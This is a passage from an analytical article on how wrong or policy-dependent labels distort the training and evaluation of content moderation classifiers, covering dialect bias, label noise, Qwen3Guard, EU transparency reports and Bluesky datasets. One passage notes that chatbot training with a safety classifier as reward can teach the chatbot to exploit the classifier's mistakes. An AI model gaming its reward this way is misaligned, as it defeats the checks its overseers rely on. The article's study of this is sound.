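The crowd workers judged offensiveness, so whether their labels were wrong depends on the policy. Some of the words the statistical model uses to identify the dialect are also mild profanity or reclaimed slurs. A site that banned all profanity might want to flag tweets containing those words, but under a policy against hate speech or harassment, a classifier trained on these labels would often wrongly remove friendly greetings.

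*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate posts in African American English as racist. Annotators' race made no difference to their ratings of those posts, so recruiting a more diverse group might not have been enough to fix the labels.

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, tested whether more training data helps when the labels are biased. They used 1,471 tweets, each labelled by about ten crowd workers, and for each tweet kept only the label from the worker most biased against African American English. They trained a classifier on ten tweets, then repeatedly added the ten it was least certain about. As the data grew, the gap in accuracy between dialects shrank towards zero when measured against the biased labels, but widened to the disadvantage of African American English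 when measured against a more careful set. The biased labels had also made African American English look like the better-served dialect.

This experiment deliberately used the worst available labels, so it shows what can happen, not what usually happens. Its more careful labels came from the first of the two datasets that Sap and colleagues had criticised. Li and colleagues trusted these labels because the annotators had been told to consider context rather than particular words, but the labels probably have some of the same bias.

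Changes to training can reduce the problem. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to detect toxic language while discouraging it from using signs of African American English. This substantially reduced false positives on posts in that dialect and had little effect on overall performance. Another approach is to estimate separate error rates for each group of speakers. In *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2023), Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky warn that a single correction for everyone may miss the errors that affect minorities, because the majority's posts dominate the estimates. With separate rates, the noise within each group can again be treated as class-dependent. But this requires someone to suspect that a group's posts are mislabelled at different rates, and to be able to identify those posts.

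Recent models handle some of these cases much better. *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* found that decisions by OpenAI's GPT-4o matched human judgements, particularly about when marginalised groups may use reclaimed slurs. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* gave several models a hate speech policy and compared their judgements of simulated posts with those of 1,854 people. The larger models' judgements were close to people's, although biases persisted.

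Problems with dialect also appear elsewhere in AI training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which learn from people's preferences to score a language model's answers, were about 4% less accurate at predicting those preferences for texts in African American English. The models also often scored the same content higher when it was in mainstream English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that the filters used to clean training text for language models remove a disproportionate amount of writing in African American English, which leaves later models with less of it to learn from.

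*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems, including two current classifiers for AI conversations, in eleven languages. The tests included hateful and harmless posts with similar wording. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling the two apart. More capable systems did better in nine languages but remained close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. The tests did not establish whether wrong labels or a shortage of examples caused the failures. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells safety tools.

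### How well models tolerate random errors

The objection that random labelling errors average out has strong experimental support. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one in a dataset of handwritten digits. Their best classifier still recognised 91% of the digits in a test with correct labels. With ten random labels for every correct one, a classifier of everyday objects reached 85% accuracy.

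The classifiers could still learn the correct digit because the random labels largely cancel out, leaving a small but consistent signal. Among 100 random labels, each of the ten digits appears about ten times. Adding the one reliable label gives the correct digit about 11 of the 101 labels, while every other digit has about ten. Rolnick and colleagues found that the classifiers also tolerated wrong labels that favoured particular digits, as long as the correct digit remained the most common label by at least a small margin.

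The classifier needed more correctly labelled digits as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed about 2,000 with ten random labels per correct one, and about 10,000 with 50. In all these experiments, label errors could depend on the correct digit but not on the image.

Language models show a similar tolerance for wrong labels, within limits. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reversed a random share of the training labels, then trained three older models to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent.

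| Model | No labels reversed | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

Llama-2, the largest of the three, did better with 30% of the labels reversed than with none, so differences of a few points probably mean little, but the losses at 40% are too large to dismiss. According to the noise formula, errors equally common in both directions should not affect a threshold of 0.5. However, the formula describes what a model would learn from unlimited data. With limited data, a model can also memorise individual wrong labels.

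Models usually learn patterns shared by many examples first and memorise the exceptions later, so stopping training at the right moment avoids much of the damage from random errors. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) found in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* that developers could use validation data that itself had wrong labels to choose when to stop. BERT, a language model widely used for classification, then lost only about 10% of its accuracy at sorting news into four topics when 70% of the training labels were wrong.

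### Why human errors are harder to resist

People mislabel ordinary posts that resemble violations, and violations that resemble ordinary posts, often for the same reason each time, so their mistakes are not random. A model can learn that reason from the text like any other pattern, so stopping training early no longer separates the correct pattern from the error.

Zhu and colleagues saw the effect with labels produced by simple rules. In one dataset of news headlines in Hausa, a West African language, a rule assigned the topic "Africa" to texts that named an African country or capital. About half of the labels were wrong, and BERT's accuracy fell by up to 35% compared with correct labels. The Hausa dataset had about 2,000 training examples, while the English news dataset had 108,000, so the difference in accuracy is not all due to the kind of error.

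Other evidence from the same experiments supports the explanation. A high penalty during training often indicates that a label is wrong, because the label contradicts what the model has learned from other examples. When the errors were random, penalties separated wrong labels from correct ones with a ROC AUC above .90. They were much less useful for rule-generated errors, which BERT learned roughly as readily as the correct labels.

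The researchers also tried several methods for handling noise, including a correction that used the true error rates for each topic. None improved accuracy by as much as 1.5 percentage points on the rule-made labels. Knowing the average error rates evidently helps little when the errors depend on particular words.

Image classifiers behave similarly with labels made by people. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) collected human labels for a standard set of images and compared them with artificial labels that had the same error rates for each category. Networks memorised the human mistakes more easily than the artificial ones. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) found that people's wrong labels tended to match the nearest group of similar images. Such a label fits what the image looks like, so a network is less likely to treat it as an exception.

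Chong and colleagues made the comparison on text, using tweets in which 17 experts had marked each word's part of speech. Crowd workers had labelled the same words. The researchers replaced up to 20% of the experts' labels with wrong ones. Some of these errors were uniform or class-dependent. Others were real human mistakes, such as all the wrong answers of one worker, or the crowd's majority answer where it differed from the experts'.

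The model's accuracy against the experts' labels stayed high under uniform and class-dependent noise. Under the more realistic human errors, it fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, even though accuracy measured against labels with the same errors appeared to improve. Identifying parts of speech is a very different task from moderation, but the mechanism does not depend on the subject. Reviewers who misread a policy in the same way would make errors at least as regular.

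### A small set of better labels

Platforms often have many cheap labels and a few better ones. In *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021) used Civil Comments, a public collection of almost two million online comments that people had rated for toxicity, to compare ways of combining the two kinds of label. No suitable dataset had separate sets of good and bad labels, so they made the bad ones. They trained nine classifiers on 220,000 comments, stopped before the classifiers had finished learning, and used the average of their scores to label other comments.

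The resulting training data had 878,620 comments with these noisy labels (95% of the total) and 46,232 with the original human labels. The researchers estimated that the noisy labels marked about 40% of toxic comments as non-toxic and 5% of non-toxic comments as toxic, though they were unsure of the first figure. They tested each method against human labels.

| Training method | ROC AUC |
|---|---|
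| Human labels only | .942–.943 |
| All labels, treated alike | .942–.943 |
| All labels, with separate outputs for human and noisy ones | .947 |
| All labels, then further training on human labels only | .949 |

Adding nearly 880,000 noisy labels to the 46,232 human labels brought no benefit when all labels were treated alike. The noisy labels became useful once the model had a final round of training on human labels. After that round, how the first stage had handled the noise hardly mattered, and a version that corrected for the estimated error rates scored almost the same as the rest.

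Improving the ranking did not reduce bias. The researchers compared harmless comments that mentioned an identity group, such as a religion or a sexual orientation, with harmless comments that did not. An unbiased classifier would give the comment that mentioned a group the higher toxicity score half the time. Every method, including training on human labels alone, did so in about 68% of comparisons. Nanda and colleagues call the human labels "clean" only because they are less biased than the artificial ones. Part of the bias may also come from the comments themselves, because those that mention certain groups are more often toxic and models exaggerate the connection.

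The noisy labels came from models that imitated human raters, so the experiment did not test what happens when reviewers share a misreading that the better labels don't contain. The results were also sensitive to small changes. When the researchers raised the noisy labels' agreement with the human ones from 95% to 95.5%, the gain from the final round of training fell from about 0.6 percentage points to 0.1.

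## What a test score means when the test labels are wrong or follow another policy

The researchers who corrupted training labels could measure the damage because they had kept a better set of labels to test against. Platforms rarely have such a set and usually test their classifiers on a held-back part of the same labelled data, so the reviewers whose mistakes got into the training labels also labelled the test data.

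### What a perfect classifier scores

Suppose a test contains 10,000 posts, of which 270 violate the policy. The reviewers who labelled the posts missed 10% of the violations (27 posts) and wrongly marked 1% of the harmless posts as violations (97). The test therefore has 340 posts labelled "violates", of which 243 are labelled correctly. A developer now tests a classifier that never makes a mistake.

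| | Key: violates | Key: does not violate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the post | 243 | 27 | 270 |
| Classifier lets it pass | 97 | 9,633 | 9,730 |
| Total | 340 | 9,660 | 10,000 |

Measured against this key, the classifier has a precision of 243 ÷ 270, or 0.90, a recall of 243 ÷ 340, or 0.71, and an F1 of 0.80. It appears to have made 124 mistakes, but the reviewers made all of them.

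The general formulas use the same letters as before: reviewers miss a share a of violations and wrongly flag a share b of harmless posts, and v is the prevalence. A perfect classifier then scores

- precision = 1 − a
- recall = (1 − a)v ÷ ((1 − a)v + b(1 − v)).

The perfect classifier's measured precision equals the reviewers' recall, and its measured recall equals their precision. Measured recall falls further here because harmless posts outnumber violations by 36 to 1, so even a 1% error rate among them produces many wrong labels. If only 10 of the 10,000 posts violated the policy, the same reviewers would catch 9 and wrongly mark 100 harmless posts, and the perfect classifier would have a measured recall of 8%.

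In the original example, a model can score above 0.80 only by repeating some of the reviewers' mistakes.

Test sets outside moderation have wrong labels too. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound, and estimated that at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong on average. An algorithm picked out suspicious labels and people checked them. On the examples with corrected labels, smaller models tended to do better than larger ones, perhaps because the larger ones had learned to reproduce systematic mistakes. In the moderation example only 1.24% of the labels are wrong, but violations are so rare that there are nearly half as many wrong labels as violations.

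### Comparing models with a flawed key

Suppose the developer tests three more classifiers on the same 10,000 posts. Model A misses 14 violations and wrongly flags 20 harmless posts, and its mistakes are unrelated to the reviewers'. Model B, which learned from the same reviewers' labels, repeats about half of the reviewers' mistakes and makes no others. Model C repeats all of the reviewers' mistakes.

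| Classifier | Real mistakes | F1 against correct labels | F1 against the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Model A | 34 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 63 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Model C | 124 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A developer who trusted the key would choose model C, the worst of the four.

A flawed key distorts a comparison of classifiers less when their mistakes are unrelated to the reviewers'. Let r be the share of real violations that such a classifier flags, and f the share of harmless posts that it flags. It then flags (243r + 97f) ÷ 340 of the posts that the key labels "violates" and (27r + 9,633f) ÷ 9,660 of the rest. The difference between these two rates is about 0.71 × (r − f). The factor of 0.71 is the same for every such classifier, so the key doesn't change their ranking on this measure, but the developer needs a larger test to detect the smaller differences between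 them.

The condition is likely to fail when a platform compares its own classifier, trained on its reviewers' labels, with a model from elsewhere. The platform's classifier could learn the reviewers' habits in training, so the test is biased in its favour.

The same problem arises when a model supplies the verdicts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes training a small chatbot to respond safely, with Qwen3Guard's judgements as part of the reward. Such training can teach a chatbot to exploit the classifier's mistakes, so the team used two other models to judge the result. In the chatbot's ordinary mode, one judge rated 86.5% of its responses safe, up from 47.5% before training. The other rated 98.1% safe, up from 64.7%. Both ratings rose sharply, but the final ratings differed by 11.6 percentage points.

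A model's score against its reviewers' labels cannot show whether the model is more accurate than those labels, because the model loses points whenever it avoids a reviewer's mistake. The evidence has to come from the posts on which the model and the labels disagree. Model A and the key disagree on 156 posts. If policy experts ruled correctly on all of them, they would side with the model 123 times and with the key 33 times. The difference of 90 is how many more mistakes the key contains than the model makes (124 − 34), because any mistakes the two share cancel out.

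Kumar and colleagues used this kind of comparison at Google, and a panel sided with their model more often than with the expert reviewer. The comparison can show which of the two is more accurate, but not how accurate either is, because the panel never sees the posts that both got wrong. There would be no disagreements for the panel to rule on with model C.

### Correct labels for a different policy

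A classifier can also lose points on a correctly labelled test if the classifier applies a different policy from the one the labels follow. Experts who rechecked the labels against the test's policy would find nothing to correct.

Two classifiers can rank differently on different benchmarks, the public test sets that developers use to compare classifiers for AI conversations. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores, on a scale up to 100, for two openly available classifiers, WildGuard and ShieldGemma. On the prompts in the Aegis benchmark, WildGuard scored 89.4 and the 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma scored 70.3. On the test set that OpenAI published with its moderation system, ShieldGemma scored 82.1 and WildGuard 72.1. The report attributes such reversals to differences in policy. Aegis has a strict policy, which suits WildGuard, while OpenAI's is more permissive.

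The team found that benchmarks differed more on prompts than on responses. They suggest that some benchmarks allow a borderline prompt because the model may still answer it safely, while others flag it to stop the risk before the model answers. A prompt asking how burglars choose houses could get either label, depending on which approach the policy takes.

### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

Qwen3Guard, the Qwen team's family of classifiers, partly addresses differences between policies by adding a third label, "controversial", to "safe" and "unsafe". The label covers content whose harmfulness depends on context or on which application's rules apply. A service treats this content as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

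Few existing training examples had the new label, so the team created more:

1. It divided the training data into two halves.
2. On one half, it trained a strict model and a loose model by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples.
3. Both models labelled the other half. Where their verdicts conflicted, the example became "controversial".
4. The team swapped the halves and repeated the process.

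It then divided the data again and used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help correct the labels. For the 4-billion-parameter classifier, this last step raised the average F1 on prompts by about 0.5 points in strict mode and 1.1 in loose mode.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* appears to contradict itself about the second step. It first describes a preliminary test in which doubling the safe examples made a model more permissive, so that it accepted some borderline items it had previously classified as unsafe. It then says that the strict model was trained with extra safe examples and the loose model with extra unsafe examples.

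The preliminary finding is consistent with the mathematics of training, because adding safe examples lowers the share of similar items labelled "unsafe", which lowers the classifier's score. The two descriptions were therefore probably swapped. This would not change which examples became controversial, because the two models disagree on the same examples whichever model is called strict.

The procedure affects what the label means. It finds examples whose classification changes when the mix of training data changes, and these are near the classifier's boundary between safe and unsafe. Policies may differ on many of these examples, but some may just be hard to classify. If the training labels consistently treat a subject as unsafe, both models will probably classify it as unsafe, even if many platforms allow it.

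Results in different languages suggest that Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label partly reflects how difficult a prompt is to classify. On RTP-LX, a multilingual benchmark of prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard classifier scored 92.1 in strict mode and 74.8 in loose mode in English, a gap of 17.3 points. In Arabic it scored 88.4 and 43.5, a gap of 44.9 points. The benchmark's policy is presumably much the same in both languages, so the gaps should be similar if the label reflected only differences in policy, unless the prompts differ a great deal.

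### How the choice of mode raises the average

The table gives the 8-billion-parameter classifier's F1 on the seven English prompt benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation test set | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
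| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 |

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives Qwen3Guard an average score of 90.0 across seven benchmarks, and states that this average uses the better of the model's two modes for each benchmark. The best competitor, PolyGuard, averages 87.0 with a single setting. Qwen3Guard would score slightly below PolyGuard if either mode were used for all seven benchmarks.

Choosing the mode after seeing the scores uses the test labels to adjust the classifier, an advantage the competing classifiers did not have. A developer could also have given those classifiers a strict and a loose threshold and reported the better result. But a company that adopts Qwen3Guard will know something about its own policy and can choose a suitable mode in advance. The average of 90.0 is a fair estimate for a company that always chooses correctly.

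The label did not make the classifier more accurate overall. On the same seven benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter version trained without the label averages 85.8, while one trained with it averages 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode. The label's benefit is that the classifier can match a policy's strictness. On ToxicChat, the option of loose mode raised the score from 71.1 to 80.9.

The choice of mode hardly affects the scores for judging AI responses. The 8-billion-parameter classifier averages 83.6 in strict mode and 83.9 with the better mode for each benchmark, compared with 79.9 for the best competitor, WildGuard. The classifier's lead in judging responses on these benchmarks therefore holds with either average, but its lead in judging prompts depends on how the team calculated the average.

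### Benchmarks with different ideas of "unsafe"

A strict and a loose mode can help only when policies differ in how much they tolerate, but policies may also differ in which subjects they cover. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks into one test with two verdicts, flag or do not flag. Roughly half of the items from each benchmark were harmful according to that benchmark's labels.

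The benchmarks label different things. BeaverTails labels a prompt and its response together and counts any of 14 kinds of harm. ToxiGen contains statements about groups of people that annotators rated for toxicity from 1 to 5. XSTest contains safe prompts that sound dangerous, along with unsafe ones for contrast. Ethics contains descriptions of actions labelled moral or immoral, so a classifier that correctly applies a policy on violence and hate speech could be marked wrong on many of its items. Hu kept each benchmark's original labels, reported results separately, and left Ethics out when comparing classifiers built for moderation.

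Even so, classifiers lost marks in the comparison for having narrower policies. ShieldGemma's policy covers four types of harm. It missed 50.2% of harmful items, including most of those from BeaverTails, while wrongly flagging only 3.8% of benign ones. Its policy must allow some of the items it missed. A company that needed all 14 types of harm covered would still be right to reject ShieldGemma, but the score does not measure how well ShieldGemma applies its own rules.

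The benchmark can also change which kind of mistake a model appears to make. Hu gave several general-purpose models the same instructions on each benchmark. Mistral-7B, an older and fairly small model, looked too lenient on BeaverTails, where it wrongly flagged 22% of benign items and missed 38% of harmful ones. It looked far too strict on Aegis, where it wrongly flagged 65% of benign items and missed 4% of harmful ones. Differences in format and difficulty probably contributed, since BeaverTails includes responses and the Aegis items are mostly prompts.

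Two of the specialised classifiers, WildGuard and Aegis, were trained on data that overlapped with the benchmarks of the same name, so they could have learned those benchmarks' policies and any mistakes in the labels. Hu reported these results separately.

It can be hard to tell a wrong label from one that follows a different policy. In one audit, two recent models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, relabelled 25 items from each of six benchmarks without seeing the existing labels. Overall they agreed closely with those labels, with kappas of .89 and .87. On Aegis, the two models agreed with each other at .91 but with the benchmark at only .68 and .61, so each rejected about four or five of its 25 labels. Those labels may be wrong, or they may be correct under Aegis's policy, which the models could have read more leniently than its writers intended. The sample is too small to conclude much, and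 someone would have to compare each disputed label with the text of the policy to find out which explanation is right.

### Accuracy reports under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to publish this kind of score as part of the "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and give figures for each official language.

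Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing Content Moderation "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, point out that the law does not specify the measure, the ground truth or the set of content to test on. To show why the measure matters, they built a filter that removed any comment containing one of ten words and ran it on 1.7 million comments from the Civil Comments collection. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but it found only a third of the toxic comments, and 42% of what it removed was not toxic. They argue that platforms should report precision and recall, because wrongful removals interfere with freedom of expression and missed violations leave people exposed to discrimination.

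The ground truth could be the law or the platform's own rules. The rules are easier to use because the platform has already turned them into instructions for reviewers, and someone would still have to do that for each country's definition of illegal speech. The test content could be everything visible on the platform or only what users have reported. Any combination of these choices could meet the duty, and each would give a different number.

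Measuring recall also takes a lot of labelling, because violations are rare among the posts that the classifier let through. Wei and colleagues estimated recall for personal attacks in six Reddit communities. In the community with the fewest attacks, estimating their frequency to within about 20% would take 7,591 randomly chosen comments. Sorting comments into groups by a classifier's score, labelling some from each group and weighting the results by group size reduced this to 5,027. People give the final verdicts, so their mistakes distort the estimate however large the sample is, while a poor classifier only makes the sorting less useful.

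The Reddit figures also depended on assumed labels. The researchers could not see the removed comments, so they counted every removal as a correctly removed personal attack. On that basis, recall was at most 10% in a politics community and 84% in a legal advice community. But the legal advice moderators also remove many comments as off topic, so their true recall for personal attacks may be much lower.

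### What the first standard reports contain

Since July 2025, a template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has required platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall, and to describe how they calculated them. The instructions do not specify whose labels should count as correct. They also require all three measures "for automatically removed content", which makes little sense for recall, because recall depends on the violations a classifier missed, and those are not among the posts it removed.

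*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the first standard reports from eight large platforms, covering July to December 2025. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official languages. The first three columns of numbers below are the platforms' overall figures.

The last column is calculated from accuracy, precision and recall. If s is the share of test items labelled "violates", missed violations make up s × (1 − recall) of the test, and wrongly flagged items make up s × recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision. These two shares add up to 1 − accuracy, so we can solve for s.

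| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share labelled "violates" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | .96 | .52 | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | .97 | .73 | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | .99 | .98 | .87 | 3–11% |
| Pinterest | .92 | .96 | .93 | 63–86% |
| Snapchat | .84 | .94 | .95 | Impossible |
| TikTok | .918 | .976 | .938 | About 96% |
| X | .988 | .998 | .987 | About 75% |
| YouTube | .989 | .864 | .0015 | About 1% |
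| YouTube advertisements | .977 | .963 | .9996 | About 59% |

The calculation assumes that a platform's three figures describe the same items. Snapchat's figures cannot, because a precision of .94 and a recall of .95 on the same items would mean an accuracy of at least .88, which is higher than the accuracy Snapchat reported. Other platforms may also have averaged results from several systems or used different samples for different measures.

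If the assumption holds, the platforms tested very different kinds of content. Violations make up far less than 96% of TikTok posts, so its test items were probably ones that its systems or users had already flagged. A recall of .938 on such items would measure how often the classifier recognised violations that something else had already found. Facebook's .52 looks much worse but may come from a harder and more informative test that included ordinary posts.

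YouTube's very low recall for user content has several possible explanations. Its automated systems may remove only a tiny share of violations. The figure may also count violations handled by people or other tools as missed. Or the reference labels may be wrong. When real violations are rare, reviewers who wrongly label even 1% of harmless videos as violations can make a good classifier's recall look very poor.

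Overall figures can also hide weak performance on particular rules. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) reports that the company automatically removed 19.3 million posts and similar items in the EU in the first half of that year, including 10.9 million for spam and about 0.2 million for bullying and harassment. If the mix was similar in the second half and every removal counted equally, raising precision for bullying and harassment from 0 to 100% would have changed Facebook's overall figure of .96 by only about one percentage point.

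TikTok's publicity shows how loosely companies can use the word "accuracy". TikTok (2025) announced an accuracy rate of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, while the standard report for the second half gives 91.8%. The second report used the new template and included comments for the first time, so the drop need not mean that moderation got worse. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that 97.6% of automated decisions in the second half were "later confirmed as accurate". This figure matches the precision in the table, so it leaves out violations that the systems missed.

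Wei and colleagues note that anyone could calculate all these measures if platforms published the four counts of correct and incorrect decisions. Readers would still need to know how often the reviewers who made the reference labels were wrong. The European Commission's template has a place for the accuracy of human reviewers, but platforms may leave it out.

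## Which content gets labelled

Violations made up about 96% of TikTok's test items and less than 1% of Facebook's, judging by each platform's accuracy figures. Because precision falls as violations become rarer, the two platforms' precision figures would not be comparable even if every label in both tests were correct. In training, a classifier can learn only from content that somebody chose to label, and that content is seldom a fair sample of what people post.

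### How the share of violations changes precision

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts. In a balanced test, with 1,000 posts of each kind, it flags 900 violations and 50 harmless posts, so its precision is 900 ÷ 950, or 0.95. If 2.7% of posts violate the policy, 1,000 posts contain 27 violations and 973 harmless posts. The classifier flags about 24 violations and 49 harmless posts, so its precision is 0.33.

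With r for recall, f for the false positive rate and v for prevalence,

precision = rv ÷ (rv + f(1 − v)).

| Share of posts that violate the policy | Precision of the same classifier |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.67 |
| 2.7% | 0.33 |
| 0.7% | 0.11 |
| 0.04% | 0.007 |

A developer can make the conversion by weighting each test item. If the prevalence is v and a share m of the test items violate the policy, each violating item counts v ÷ m times and each harmless one (1 − v) ÷ (1 − m) times. For the balanced test and a prevalence of 2.7%, the weights are 0.054 and 1.946. The 900 correct flags then count as 48.6 and the 50 wrong ones as 97.3, which again gives a precision of 0.33.

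The correction can be large. *NaijaHate* (2024) found hate speech in 0.16% of a real sample of Nigerian tweets, compared with 31% of typical English test sets. The classifier above has a precision of 0.89 at the 31% rate but only 0.03 at the 0.16% rate.

Reweighting assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same outside the test, but they often change. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had people label 240,000 tweets chosen at random from one day in 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7% were hateful. Publicly available models had an average precision (roughly, precision averaged over all levels of recall) of 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

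Part of that drop comes from the lower prevalence, but the content was also different. Offensive but not hateful tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language or country. On average, they made up almost a third of the best model's 50 top-ranked tweets. The academic datasets also focused on different target groups from those attacked most on Twitter. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better, but no weighting can make up for kinds of content that a test leaves out.

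### Violations that nobody reviews

Verification bias is the distortion that arises when a test's result decides who gets a more reliable check. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains it with the example of prostate cancer. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy only when a blood test result is above some threshold, so they learn little about the cancers that the blood test misses. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, checking only the positive results makes a test appear to miss fewer cases and raise more false alarms than it really does.

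Platforms create the same bias when people review only the posts that a classifier flags or users report. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 posts violate the policy.

| | Violates | Does not violate | Reviewed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the post | 600 | 400 | Yes |
| Only users report it | 100 | 900 | Yes |
| Neither | 300 | 97,700 | No |

The classifier's real recall is 60%. But the platform knows of only 700 violations, so it calculates a recall of 600 ÷ 700, or 86%. It also calculates a false positive rate of 31%, because the classifier flagged 400 of the 1,300 harmless posts that people reviewed. The real rate is 0.4%. Only its figure for precision is correct, because people review every flagged post. If users reported 50 of the missed violations instead of 100, measured recall would rise to 92%, although the classifier would be no better.

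The biased figure is still useful. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, that confirmed reports set a ceiling on recall, however few people report violations. In the example, the classifier missed at least 100 violations, so its recall cannot be above 86%. If a tenth of the confirmed reports were mistaken, the ceiling would be 87%. Successful appeals limit precision in the same way. If a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals, its precision is at most 95.3%, provided the reversals correct real mistakes.

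To estimate recall, reviewers have to look for violations among posts that nobody flagged or reported. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this for a model that detects low-quality content. People review the items the model escalates and audit some of those it passes. The system records each item's chance of being audited, q, and weights each audited item by 1/q when it estimates the miss rate.

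If the platform in the example audited 1% of the 98,000 unreviewed posts, it would expect to find three violations. Each would represent 100 violations among the unreviewed posts, which gives the correct total of 300 and a recall of 60%. But because the sample would contain so few violations, the 95% confidence interval for recall would run from about 38% to 79%. In simulations, the study of prostate screening and similar tests found statistical corrections for verification bias inadequate when there are few false negatives.

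Audits of annotators can have the same gap. For each category, OpenAI's auditors checked ten items that annotators had labelled undesired and ten that the model had scored above 0.5. Markov and colleagues used the second group to estimate the annotators' recall, but neither group could include a violation that both the annotator and the model had missed.

Retraining on reviewed posts can make a classifier's blind spots worse, as Gao and colleagues warn. If the platform labels the unreviewed posts "does not violate", the 300 missed violations become wrong labels. If it leaves those posts out, the classifier never learns from them.

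On Bluesky, people and software mostly label different kinds of content. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) studied public records of labels on 10.7 million posts from 2025. Software applies most labels for sexual and graphic images, usually within seconds. People apply most of the labels for rude, intolerant or threatening posts and for sexual artwork, typically after several days. Those four labels made up only about 4% of the total.

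However, in a random sample of 1,000 posts, the researchers judged 27 unsafe, and 17 of these fell outside the categories that software handles. Bluesky had labelled none of those 17, but it had labelled six of the other ten. Singh and colleagues explain that human moderators usually see only posts that somebody has reported or a system has surfaced. A training set built from Bluesky's labels would therefore consist mostly of sexual images, and many of its rude or threatening posts would be ones that somebody had reported.

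### Four samples of Bluesky posts

In September 2026, the same research group released ModerationBench, the dataset that Majumdar and colleagues used to compare AI models with Bluesky's own moderation. It has four samples of about 1,000 posts because the group could not answer all of its questions with a single sample.

| Sample | How the researchers chose the posts | Labelled by Bluesky | Judged unsafe by annotators |
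|---|---|---|---|
| Random | At random from all public posts, with equal numbers from each month, March to December 2025 | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Moderated | From posts that Bluesky had labelled, with equal numbers from nine categories | 100% | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts that most resembled the moderated ones | 0% | 34.6% |
| Safe | From 194 verified accounts of news media, universities, governments and other organisations | 0% | 0% |

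To find the near-moderated posts, the group used a model to turn the text and image of each of 40 million posts into a list of 2,048 numbers, with similar posts getting similar lists. For each moderated post, they then picked the closest match that Bluesky had not labelled. This sample has 988 posts, according to the *ModerationBench* dataset page, because the search covered only moderated posts without video.

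Before labelling the four samples, the two annotators labelled 100 trial posts, discussed their disagreements and wrote rules for difficult cases. They agreed with a kappa of .813 across all the posts, and a third researcher settled most of the remaining disagreements.

Agreement was lower where violations were rare. The two annotators initially disagreed about 31 of the random posts, more than the 27 they finally judged unsafe. Discussion settled 21 of the disagreements and the third researcher decided ten. Even if both annotators had independently flagged all 27 unsafe posts, kappa for the random sample would have been only about .62. The figure of .813 is higher mainly because the moderated and near-moderated samples contain so many clear violations.

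The 34.6% applies only to posts that the researchers picked out of 40 million because they resembled known violations. It does not mean that Bluesky misses a third of unsafe posts, or that a third of its unlabelled posts are unsafe. The random sample, which had 21 unsafe posts without a label in every 1,000, gives the better estimate of how much Bluesky misses.

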